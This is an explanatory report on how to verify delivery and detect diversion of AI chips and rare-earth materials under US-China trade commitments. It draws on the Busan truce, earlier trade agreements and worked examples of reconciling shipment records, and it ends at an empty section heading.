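# Verifying the delivery of promised AI chips and rare-earth inputs

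## The goods, the promises and the stages of delivery

AI systems run on specialized processors, and both the processors and the factories that make them depend on small amounts of rare earths, a family of 17 metals. The United States controls exports of the most advanced processors, which American firms design. China controls exports of many rare earths and refines 91 percent of the world's supply, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Each government has used its position in trade negotiations with the other. Their current truce dates from a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two sides extended the truce in November 2026 to January 10, 2027. Companies also make promises, in purchase contracts and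 in assurances to licensing officials.

Delivery means that the promised goods have reached the intended recipient. A license, a signed order or a loaded truck is not yet a delivery. Diversion means that goods go to a user, place or use other than the authorized one. It can happen in transit or long after a complete and punctual delivery, so evidence of delivery does not show whether goods were diverted, or vice versa.

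### How accelerators reach a buyer

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor whose circuits suit the arithmetic of AI models, mainly very large numbers of multiplications done in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, such as the H200 and the GB300.

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. TSMC does most of its advanced fabrication in Taiwan. Nvidia is adding suppliers in the Americas, but its supply chain is still mainly in Asia. An American-designed chip may therefore cross several borders before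 its first sale.

Most accelerators ship inside servers. A server typically holds four to eight GPUs and a rack holds dozens of servers, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia also sells a liquid-cooled system that joins 72 of its Blackwell GPUs. One line on an invoice may therefore represent one chip, eight or 72, and two accurate records of the same consignment can show different quantities if one lists chips and the other lists boxes.

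Chips also reach customers by different routes, several of which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and some from resellers. The resellers get their stock from a handful of big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which rarely sell to end customers themselves. The resellers are small, numerous and spread across the world, and Avellar and Grunewald think it infeasible to follow every chip through them. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for a chip that a reseller sells on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert it.

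The first buyer of an Nvidia chip may not be the end customer. *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual filing, separates direct customers from indirect customers, who buy through them. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, two direct customers accounted for 36 percent of revenue. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion, but Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data-center portion came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The company sorts revenue by the customer's headquarters and cautions that the shipping location may be different, so the Taiwan figure does not show where the chips are.

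Export paperwork distinguishes the consignee, the party the seller ships the goods to, from the end user, the party that finally uses them. A reseller in Singapore might be the consignee for servers whose end user is a cloud company in Malaysia.

### Rare earths in chip factories and data centers

Rare earths trade as oxides and other compounds, as metals and as finished magnets. Magnets are the leading use worldwide, according to the US Geological Survey's data sheet *Rare Earths* (2026). The Center on Global Energy Policy attributes 96 percent of consumption by value to the magnetic rare earths.

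The hard disk drives in data centers contain such magnets and use neodymium, praseodymium and dysprosium to read and write data precisely, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Capturing Rare Earth Material from Hard Disk Drives*. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, estimates that a server contains only 0.7 to 5 grams of rare earths, depending on its disk drives. The estimate is for standard servers, and data on AI-specific ones are scarce. At the top of that range, the 125 eight-GPU servers that hold 1,000 accelerators would contain 625 grams. Each motor in an electric car uses much more of the same magnet material, roughly 1 to 2 kilograms.

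Chipmakers worry about shortages further upstream, in the equipment that makes the chips. An etching machine carves circuits into a wafer with plasma, a corrosive, electrically charged gas that also corrodes the machine's chamber. Particles from the corroded surfaces then fall on the wafer and can ruin the devices. A coating of yttrium oxide slows the corrosion. Entegris' *Precision Engineered Techniques for Coating Plasma Chamber Components* describes such coatings, together with anodized aluminum, as the long-standing industry norm, and Saint-Gobain, a French materials company, lists yttrium oxide coatings among the most common in dry-etch chambers.

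Both companies sell materials to chipmakers and have an interest in saying so, but trade reporting supports their account. In the TechSpot article *The world is running out of yttrium*, Jacobs quoted an industry executive who rated the severity of the yttrium shortage at nine out of ten. In February 2026, Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* also reported a shortage of scandium, which has small uses in advanced chip processing and packaging. The world produces only some tens of tons of scandium a year. Neither shortage had cut chip output by then.

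Chipmaking, however, is a minor use of yttrium. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026), another US Geological Survey sheet, ranks ceramics and phosphors first among the metal's uses. Jet engine makers also need it for heat-resistant coatings. A ton of yttrium that arrives in the United States may therefore not go to chipmaking at all.

Chipmakers flatten wafers between production steps with polishing slurries that can contain cerium oxide. The published evidence on how much they depend on cerium is thinner than for yttrium. A table by the consultancy EY (2025) lists polishing compounds among cerium's key applications. Metals Mine's *Rare Earths Are Helping to Power the AI Revolution*, a short item on a news aggregator, describes cerium oxide as required for precision semiconductor manufacturing but gives no quantities.

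The optical parts that carry data also use rare earths. Erbium amplifies light in long fibers. It "drives our internet," the researcher Tian Zhong says in Science News' *How rare earth elements’ hidden properties make modern technology possible*. Johnston notes that yttrium is used in fiber optics, optical glass and the crystals of some communication lasers.

Gallium, germanium and indium are not rare earths, though electronics makers use all three and they appear in the same headlines. *US Import Dependency and China’s Share*, a chart of Geological Survey data by the think tank Third Way, marks yttrium and scandium as rare earths but not gallium, germanium or indium. Official texts can make the distinction unclear. A White House fact sheet on Trump's visit to China in May 2026 listed indium with yttrium, scandium and neodymium under the heading of "rare earths and other critical minerals."

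The difference matters for checking promises because China restricts the two groups under separate measures. Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027. Its pause on additional rare-earth controls runs out on January 10. A gallium shipment is therefore evidence only about the suspended ban, not about the rare-earth controls. Only some rare earths need a Chinese license. The controls of April 2025 cover samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. Erbium is on a later list, which the truce suspended, and cerium is on neither list.

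### What the parties promise

A supply commitment is a promise by a state or company to provide, permit or buy a stated good, with or without a stated quantity. What counts as breaking it depends on its wording.

Some commitments promise only permission to export. In November 2025 the United States announced that China would issue general licenses for rare earths, which cover repeated shipments to a named customer over a set period instead of requiring a permit for each one. By December China had begun to issue them to selected exporters, Johnston writes, while the April controls stayed in force. Such a promise specifies no tonnage, so a government can comply with its terms while exporting little. Something similar happened after the two countries reached an earlier truce in Geneva in May 2025. China never formally withdrew from the truce but was slow to issue licenses. *Trump Strikes a Deal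 to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that June that Chinese officials had approved only about 25 percent of the hundreds of applications made since April.

A commitment to supply or buy a quantity is easier to check against records. The mining company Serra Verde has agreed to sell its entire production of four magnetic rare earths from a Brazilian deposit, for fifteen years, to a buyer with US government backing. A checker can compare tons produced with tons delivered. But because the promise is for a share of output, a bad year at the mine would reduce deliveries without breaching it. The promise also excludes yttrium, which the Center on Global Energy Policy expects to make up 42 percent of the mine's full output. Some purchase commitments are stated in money instead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing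 capacity stood at $390 billion in late October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but outsiders can't convert that total into a number of parts without the contract prices.

Finally, a buyer may promise to keep the goods with an approved user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of sensitive goods, runs such a program for trusted foreign data centers. Avellar and Grunewald describe how operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. China also requires applicants for its rare-earth licenses to declare the end user, and its ban on exports to US military users remains in effect while other restrictions are suspended, according to an analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export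 of critical minerals* (2026).

### From permission to continued presence

Promised goods can pass through seven stages. The exporting government permits the export, if permission is required. The customer places an order, sometimes before the government grants the license. The seller hands the goods to a carrier, and customs officers clear them out of one country and into another. The recipient takes delivery. If the goods are chips, technicians then install them and connect them to power and a network. After that, the goods have to stay where they are for as long as the license conditions last.

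Goods can stop at any of these points. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China. When Nvidia filed its annual report later that month, it had delivered no chips and earned nothing under the license, and it did not know whether China would let the chips in. The license also required the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment, and importing them for inspection would incur a 25 percent tariff.

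A hypothetical example shows how the counts come to differ. A cloud company orders 1,000 accelerators through a distributor, in 125 servers of eight chips each.

| Stage | Chips | What accounts for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 1,200 | The license sets a ceiling and leaves room for a later order |
| Order | 1,000 | The company buys what it can pay for now |
| Shipment | 960 | Five servers are waiting for parts |
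| Customs clearance | 880 | Ten servers are stuck at the border over a paperwork error |
| Receipt by the end user | 800 | The distributor still has ten servers in its warehouse |
| Installation | 640 | The data center has power for only 80 of its 100 servers |
| Presence six weeks later | 760 | The company has installed 15 more servers and sold five, still in their crates, to an unapproved buyer |

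Every number in the table is correct. The seller can truthfully report that it has shipped 96 percent of the order, and the customer can truthfully report that it has received 80 percent. Delivery means arrival at the intended recipient, so the amount delivered is 800.

Suppose nothing else moves in those six weeks. The data center is then 240 chips short of the order, but 200 of these are just late: 40 are with the seller, 80 at the border and 80 with the distributor. The other 40 have gone to someone who should not have them. An investigator who treated the whole gap as smuggling would overstate the diversion sixfold. Someone who checked only working machines would miss the diversion, because the five servers had never been switched on. Avellar and Grunewald identify the same limitation in location verification. This method estimates a chip's location from how fast it responds to a server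 at a known place, so it cannot locate a chip that is still in a crate.

Rare earths are harder to follow to the end of this sequence. A server has a serial number, but yttrium oxide is no longer a separate item once a coating firm sprays it onto a part, and many magnets cross borders inside finished drives and motors. For most of these goods, a checker can hope to confirm receipt and perhaps first use.

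### Did enough arrive, and did it go only where it should?

The two questions call for different evidence. American officials mostly ask whether enough of China's rare earths arrived, which is a question about totals. In July 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said "We are getting a flow of rare earths," but granted that China's compliance was "not perfect," NDTV Profit reported. Customs totals and buyers' receiving records can largely show whether enough arrived, and an error of a few percent rarely changes the answer. The total has to be for the right material, though, because a good month for magnet shipments does not help a company that needs yttrium. The same article cited a survey of US companies in which some rare earths remained "nearly unobtainable."

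The US government asks whether accelerators went only where they should. A total cannot show this for any goods, because it does not identify particular items. In the invented case, the customer's report that it received 800 chips was true on the day and remains true after five servers have left. The quantities in US license applications and export filings have the same limit. Avellar and Grunewald observe that these quantities add up shipments over time and do not record what is on site now. A checker therefore needs to know which units should be present, and has to look again later.

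Checking for diversion requires much more evidence than checking quantity. Suppose five of the 100 delivered servers are gone, and an inspector picks ten at random from the list of serial numbers and asks to see them. The chance that all ten are there is (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 58 percent, so the inspector would probably find nothing wrong. This hardly matters for checking quantity, since 95 percent of the delivered servers are in place, but the inspector would have failed to detect that 40 accelerators are in the wrong hands.

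Remote use is a borderline case of diversion. A data center can keep a chip in its approved rack but rent computing time on it to a customer the exporting government would have refused. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips through data centers abroad, Bloomberg reported. Serial numbers and location checks are of little use against remote access, so the evidence would have to come from the data center's customer records.

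## How agreements define and measure compliance

Good records of what arrived do not settle whether a supplier kept its promise. The two sides must also have agreed on what would count as keeping it. For anyone to verify a promise, they have to fix five things:

- A product, described closely enough that a customs officer or a buyer can tell whether a given shipment counts. "Rare earths" is too broad.
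- A quantity or a benchmark, such as 40 tons, a fifth of a market, or as much as the year before.
- A period. A supplier that has promised 120 tons a year can ship nothing until December and still keep its word.
- A data source. The exporter's and the importer's records of the same trade often disagree, and each side will prefer the record that suits it.
- A way to settle disagreements, such as a panel whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept.

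Suppose China promised that its companies would ship 40 tons of yttrium oxide to American buyers in every quarter of 2027, with Chinese customs statistics as the measure and a joint panel to rule on any dispute within 60 days. Anyone able to read the statistics could tell by May whether China had kept its promise for the first quarter. The Busan truce is much vaguer. Two older trade agreements came closer to this example, but both still had problems.

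### The 20 percent target for chips in Japan

The United States and Japan signed an arrangement on semiconductor trade on September 2, 1986, and the US government sent the text to GATT, the world trade body at the time (GATT, *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*, 1986). American chipmakers had complained that Japanese buyers shut them out. The arrangement became famous for a 20 percent figure, which the two governments put in a side letter and at first kept secret.

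That letter, available in the World and Japan Database as *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), is oddly indirect. Japan recognized the US industry's "expectation" that foreign-affiliated companies would raise their sales to "at least slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years." It considered that this could happen and welcomed it, but added that the result would depend on competition, the foreign companies' sales efforts, Japanese buyers and both governments.

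The letter specifies a product, a benchmark and a period. It is less clear whether it contains a promise, because Japan only acknowledged someone else's expectation. The passage on market share also gives no method for calculating the share, and the two governments later calculated it differently.

They disagreed about chips that a company ships to itself. IBM made chips abroad and sent them to IBM Japan. According to Tech Monitor, Japan counted these shipments as foreign sales and the United States did not. If in-house shipments go into the market total as well as the foreign total, the two formulas are:

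US share = foreign companies' sales to outside buyers ÷ all sales to outside buyers

Japanese share = (foreign companies' sales to outside buyers + in-house shipments) ÷ (all sales to outside buyers + in-house shipments)

As the two governments negotiated a renewal of the arrangement, the American method gave a foreign share of 13 percent and the Japanese method gave 19 percent, against a target of 20 percent. Fairly small in-house shipments could explain the whole difference. If foreign companies supply 13 of an open market of 100, adding in-house shipments of 7.4 to both the foreign total and the market raises the share to 20.4 / 107.4, or 19 percent. A separate Tech Monitor report from the same period gave the two figures as 13.1 and 17.9 percent.

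Both governments could reach their figures without falsifying anything. The better formula depends on the purpose of the target, which the 1986 negotiators had not put in writing. IBM's shipments belong in the count if the aim was to get foreign-made chips into Japanese products, but not if it was to find out whether Japanese buyers would deal with foreign sellers, because IBM Japan was always likely to buy from its parent.

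The agreement had no arbiter, so the United States judged compliance itself. President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and imposed a 100 percent tariff on some Japanese goods. The tariff still applied to $165 million of imports when the renewal talks began. In those talks, Japan was willing to accept 20 percent as a target if it did not have to guarantee the result and the United States removed the tariff.

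The two governments signed the new arrangement in June 1991, and this time they gave some attention to how figures would be calculated. A note to the text, which *Japan-United States* (1992) reproduces, requires "consistent treatment of product valuations." Because the arrangement had no enforcement measures, Bartl reported sincere doubts in *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* about whether it would work, and thought its success would depend on the parties' willingness to work within it.

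The published foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, just in time for the new deadline at the end of that year. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* reports that the share later passed 29 percent, and credits market forces and good business decisions. The American industry association credited the agreement, and Tech Monitor reported that Japanese officials privately agreed about the gains up to the renewal. A market-share figure can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't explain why foreign companies sold more.

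### Purchase promises in dollars

The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, was far more exact. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. An annex divided this sum by year and category and identified the goods by tariff code. The two governments agreed to use official Chinese and US trade data to determine whether China had made the purchases. They would discuss disagreements at successively higher levels, up to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. The agreement still had no neutral judge, and if those talks failed, the complaining side could impose its own remedy.

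The agreement produced a measurable result, but the level of compliance depended on the benchmark. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China had bought about 58 percent of what it had committed to buy, but none of the additional $200 billion. The full commitment was roughly $500 billion, of which some $300 billion would have repeated 2017's purchases in each of two years. China bought about $290 billion, which was 58 percent of the total but less than the $300 billion baseline.

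The Phase One agreement meets most of the five-part test, yet China missed its purchase target by a wide margin. The precise terms made the shortfall easy to establish but did not lead China to buy more.

Promises to buy AI chips have been looser. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips for its computing centers. The statement gives an amount and a rough product, but "intends" is weaker than "will," and the chip purchases have no end date, although the energy purchases in the same statement run through 2028. There is also no agreed data source. Customs figures would be a poor one because Nvidia's chips come mostly from Asia and can reach a European data center without entering the United States. Europe could buy $40 billion worth of them while US export statistics showed very little. Sellers'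 revenue figures or buyers' invoices would be better evidence, but the statement does not oblige anyone to produce them. It would also be hard to say who had broken the promise, because private companies make most of these purchases and the EU cannot order them to buy.

### Different accounts of the Busan truce

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, their governments did not publish a joint text. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, noted that a formal agreement was said to be coming but that the White House had so far released only a fact sheet. NDTV Profit reported that by the following July, US negotiators had not persuaded China to put anything specific in writing about access to critical raw materials.

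Outsiders therefore have to rely on what each government said about the deal. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which licenses rare-earth exports, released remarks by a spokesperson. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House issued a second fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), with different wording.

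| | White House, November 2025 | MOFCOM, after Busan | White House, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2025 | China will suspend them | China will suspend them for one year | No mention |
| Controls of April 2025 | China will "effectively eliminate" all current and proposed controls | No mention | No mention, but China will "address U.S. concerns" about shortages |
| General licenses | China will issue them for US end users and their suppliers | No mention | No mention |
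| Materials | Rare earths as a group, gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite | None by name | Yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as examples |
| Quantity of rare earths | None | None | None |
| Quantities of other goods | 25 million tons of soybeans a year, 2026 to 2028 | None | 200 Boeing aircraft; $17 billion a year of other farm goods |

The two governments agreed about the October 2025 controls, which are the easiest part to check. China had to publish a legal notice to suspend them, and it did. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the suspension covered controls on five more rare earths, including erbium, and on rare-earth equipment. China also held back a rule that would have required a Chinese license to resell certain foreign-made products if as little as 0.1 percent of their content was a controlled Chinese rare earth. The suspension took effect on November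 7, 2025, and was to last until November 10, 2026.

The American and Chinese accounts differ on the controls of April 2025, which cover yttrium. The White House describes general licenses as the "de facto removal" of all the controls that China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM says that China is suspending the October measures and does not mention April's. If an American coating company waits six months for a license to import yttrium, China has broken its word by the White House's account, but by MOFCOM's its officials are applying a law that they never offered to lift. Shipment records could not settle which account is right.

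China did later begin issuing general licenses, so the American account had some basis. But the fact sheet does not specify how many licenses China would issue or how quickly, even though it commits China to buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025.

The May 2026 wording names four materials, so a checker knows which ones to track, but it is weaker in nearly every other respect. It now commits China only to "address" American concerns, which China could plausibly claim to have done by holding a meeting. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* noted that the phrase "effectively eliminate" had disappeared, and took this as implicit acceptance that the April licensing system would stay. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reported that China did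 not mention rare earths in its own summary of the summit, and quoted industry experts who regarded the American announcement as political positioning. Their reading of the text seems right. Chinese negotiators may have offered something in private, but outsiders have no terms to hold them to.

At the May summit the two presidents also created a US-China Board of Trade, which the White House said would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods." Rare earths may well fall outside that category, since US officials call critical minerals a national security priority, so the board may not provide the missing forum for disputes over them.

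The effect of leaving out a quantity became obvious in September 2026, when Greer, the US trade representative, reviewed China's record on television. According to Fakti's *US seeks to increase rare earths supplies from China*, he said that the paperwork was in place for about 150 of the 200 aircraft, and that China was about halfway through its soybean purchases and had bought about $4 billion of the other farm goods. He had no such figure for rare earths, and said only that the United States wanted larger, smoother and more regular supplies.

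### The argument over who broke the truce

American officials have mostly raised their complaints in private. NDTV Profit reported in July 2026 that staff at the White House and the trade representative's office had concluded that China was not abiding by the administration's "understanding" of the deal. They were reluctant to say so publicly, partly because Trump was planning to host Xi in September and partly because China might cut off supplies altogether. The lack of public complaints in those months is therefore weak evidence that the US government was satisfied.

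The complaints had some substance. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment, sent executives to Beijing to ask why materials vital to its manufacturing were not arriving. Some US companies had waited more than six months for licenses, according to Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026), and Chinese exports of yttrium to the United States were at about half their 2024 level even though other countries were receiving large shipments. The comparison with 2024 is informative, but reporters and analysts chose that benchmark, and neither side's account of Busan includes a promise to restore that year's volumes.

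Reuters also found suppliers choosing not to ship, a kind of shortfall that the American fact sheets do not cover. In August China imposed sanctions on the Responsible Business Alliance, a US organization that monitors supply chains. A handful of Chinese suppliers then stopped shipping rare earths to American customers because they feared that Beijing would punish them for cooperating with a related audit program. Other firms had already stopped, and one source knew of four cases in which the seller feared that the material would be resold to banned users. These refusals count against China if it promised that materials would flow, especially because its own sanctions caused some of them, but they are not a breach if it promised only to issue licenses.

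China rejects the charge, maintaining that its export controls comply with international rules, and accuses the United States of violating the truce. Reuters reported that when American officials raised rare earths in meetings, their Chinese counterparts replied that actions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, were violations. The FCC had restricted Chinese testing labs, drones, routers and undersea cables, among other things. By December 2026, MOFCOM had counted more than 20 such measures since Busan, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

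China's complaint also covers AI chips. The US Commerce Department's rule of November 16, 2026, on remote access to advanced chips also requires licenses to ship them to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department considers smugglers likely to divert them from there to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the "common understandings reached by the two sides," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Greer answered that the rule closed loopholes and was not a new policy.

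China's accusation has the same weakness as the American one. In both governments' accounts of Busan, the United States promised to lower tariffs, to suspend an action against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding, and to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. That rule extends US export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted entities. Neither account includes a promise to avoid new FCC measures or new chip controls in other countries. Reviving the Affiliates Rule during that year would have been a definite breach, but to call the FCC's actions a breach, China has to rely on a broader understanding between the two presidents, whose terms nobody outside the talks can read.

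China might reply that the new measures defeat the purpose of a truce even if they do not violate its terms. That is a reasonable political complaint, and the Americans make much the same one about slow licenses, but neither complaint can be verified the way a soybean purchase can.

### The extension to January 10, 2027

At the September summit in Washington, the two sides extended the truce instead of writing more precise terms. Greer later said that they had previously agreed on two six-month extensions but settled on two months because of concerns about compliance. MOFCOM described the shorter period as "space" for both sides to evaluate how they were carrying out their arrangements, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*. On November 9, China issued the notice that put the extension into effect for its October 2025 controls.

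Three days earlier, Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken by video with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Greer's office said he had asked for "concrete actions" on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and the Treasury said it would closely assess China's implementation. China raised "serious concerns" about recent American restrictions. The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance* reported both accounts.

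Greer has described the shortfall in rare earths in three ways that are not equivalent. In July he told a Senate committee that supplies were "not as much as we would want" (Seth, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*, 2026). In October he told Bloomberg that they were below the volume and pace the two sides had agreed to, according to The Straits Times. On November 20, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, he said that a further extension largely depended on whether the United States got rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need" (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

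The US government alone decides what it wants, but what American companies need can be investigated, for example by surveying their orders and stocks, though companies have reason to overstate their needs when supplies are uncertain. A breach could be shown only against an agreed volume, and the October remark implies that one exists. Negotiators may have settled on a figure in private, but the fact sheets of November 2025 and May 2026 contain none. NDTV Profit's report in July that China would put nothing specific in writing also makes a detailed schedule unlikely, at least before then. Greer may have meant only that licenses were slower than Chinese officials had led him to expect.

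He predicted in the same November interview that shipments would rise and that both sides would create the conditions for an extension. He said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests about licenses. Greer also insisted that the United States was complying with the agreement.

Relations got worse over the following two weeks. The Trump administration announced plans for new 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, in line with its earlier agreement with China, and warned that it could double them if talks collapsed. On November 30 China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components. Hours later three US agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China and noted that Beijing had previously "weaponised" its control of rare earths. MOFCOM protested the next day, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning,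 says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December they had not agreed on a further extension, and Greer had not said publicly how many tons would secure one.

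## Shipment records and reports to governments

If China and the United States agreed on a tonnage, someone would have to count what crossed the border. The first evidence is the ordinary commercial paperwork that sellers, carriers, importers and warehouses produce, mainly to get paid and clear customs.

### The papers behind one consignment

Suppose that in early 2027 a server builder in California sells 50 servers, each with eight accelerators, to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. A reseller in Singapore arranges the sale, but the servers fly directly from California to Malaysia. The sale produces at least seven records.

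| Record | Who writes it | Who can normally see it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buyer | Buyer and seller | The buyer asked for the goods |
| Export classification | The seller or manufacturer | The parties and US officials | Which controls the seller thinks apply |
| Electronic export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder | US agencies and the filer | What the exporter declared before departure |
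| Air waybill or bill of lading | The carrier or forwarder | Shipper, carrier, consignee, customs | A carrier accepted a number of packages |
| Import declaration | The importer or its customs broker | The importing country's customs | Someone declared the goods on entry |
| Warehouse receipt | The warehouse operator | The warehouse and its customer | Packages reached an address |
| Serial-number list | The builder, and later the recipient | The parties, and investigators who ask | Which machines someone packed or unpacked |

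Buyers often change or cancel purchase orders, so an order is weak evidence of later shipment or delivery. US officials see some orders because companies applying for a license to export AI chips or servers have to submit them, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

The seller normally chooses a product's Export Control Classification Number itself, so a wrong number can be a mistake or an attempt to disguise the product. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Numbers ending in ".z" cover products that belong mainly in another category but also contain such chips. The classification number is separate from the HS code on a customs form, which determines the tariff.

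Before the servers leave, the exporter or its forwarder sends the US government an electronic filing that lists the parties, goods, quantity, value, classification and destination. The system returns an Internal Transaction Number, which the carrier needs before departure. Exporters can usually skip the filing for goods worth $2,500 or less. Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* points out that this exemption does not cover ".z" items, so splitting a consignment of them into small parcels does not remove the duty to file. The transaction number proves that the system accepted a filing, but nobody has necessarily compared that filing with the contents of the crates.

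An air waybill is a receipt for packages, and a bill of lading is the equivalent for sea freight. Either is good evidence that a carrier took 30 crates, but because the crates are usually sealed, it is poor evidence of what was in them. A waybill may also not name the customer. A forwarder that combines several customers' cargo gives each customer a "house" waybill, but the airline's "master" waybill lists only the forwarder and its agent at the destination, so an investigator who had only the master waybill would not find the cloud company on it.

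In Malaysia the importer or its broker declares the goods, and customs officers release them, often without opening a crate. The warehouse receipt comes closest to showing delivery, but only if the warehouse belongs to the end user or operates on its behalf. A receipt from the reseller's warehouse would show that the servers still had to go from the reseller to the end user.

In shipment records, only the serial numbers identify particular machines. The builder lists them at packing, and the recipient can scan the machines on arrival and check them against the list. Each accelerator inside a server also has its own serial number. If the list covers only the outer cases, someone could remove the accelerators and every listed number would still match.

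Many shipments have no US export filing because they do not leave from the United States. When a contractor assembles a server in Taiwan and flies it to Malaysia, for example, the exporter declares it to Taiwan's customs. US controls can still apply, because a controlled foreign-made chip stays subject to US rules after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026). Since most of Nvidia's supply chain is in Asia, US officials have legal authority over many shipments for which they hold no export record.

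### Reconciling the records

Reconciliation means setting the records of one transaction side by side and accounting for every difference. Suppose the builder ships 30 of the servers on January 28 and the other 20 on February 2. On February 8 an auditor has these entries:

| Record | Entry | In servers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 400 accelerators | 50 |
| Export filings | 30 servers in January, 20 in February | 50 |
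| Air waybills | 30 crates, then 18 | 48 |
| Import declarations | 30 servers, then 18 | 48 |
| Warehouse receipts | 48 servers | 48 |
| Builder's serial-number list | 50 numbers | 50 |
| Warehouse scan | 48 numbers, 45 of them on the builder's list | 48 |

The auditor first checks which parties the documents name. The subsidiary appears on the purchase order and the warehouse receipts, and the reseller appears on the invoice. However, the second import declaration lists the importer as a company that appears nowhere else. This company may be a customs broker, in which case the subsidiary can produce the contract that appointed it.

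A vetting form from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contains other useful questions: whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, whether the sale involves several forwarders in third countries or a payment from a country with no other part in it, and whether the quantity is too large for the size of the company. BIS wrote the form for chip factories to use when checking chip designers, but the questions suit servers equally well. A "yes" is only a reason to look further, because many honest buyers use forwarders.

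The auditor next converts the quantities to a single unit. The order for 400 accelerators is an order for 50 servers, which matches the 30 shipped in January plus the 20 in the February filing. But the February waybill lists only 18 crates, one per server. Perhaps the aircraft was full and the airline held two crates for a later flight. If so, there will soon be a third waybill for two crates, then another import declaration and another receipt. If these records don't appear within a week or two, either the filing was wrong or two servers went somewhere else.

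A shipment's weight gives a rough check on its contents. If a crated server weighs 170 kilograms, 30 of them should weigh about 5,100 kilograms, and a waybill for 3,500 would suggest that some crates held something lighter. Airlines charge by weight and need it to balance the aircraft, so they have their own reasons to record it accurately.

The serial number check comes last, and here it reveals the most serious problem. Suppose the two late crates arrive on February 11 and both of their numbers are on the builder's list. The warehouse has now received 50 servers and every count agrees, but only 47 of the serial numbers match. Three listed servers are missing and three unlisted ones have taken their places, which leaves 24 accelerators unaccounted for.

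This could also have an innocent reason. The builder may have replaced three faulty servers just before packing and forgotten to update the list. Its repair records would then show the three missing servers still in California and their replacements leaving the factory. If the records instead show that all 50 listed servers left, someone swapped three of them on the way, and the auditor needs a physical inspection.

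No one normally holds all of these records. The builder has the early ones, the subsidiary has the later ones, and each government sees mostly what companies file on its side of the border. A company can ask its trading partner for the rest, but the partner supplying them may be involved in the diversion.

### Import certificates and delivery verification

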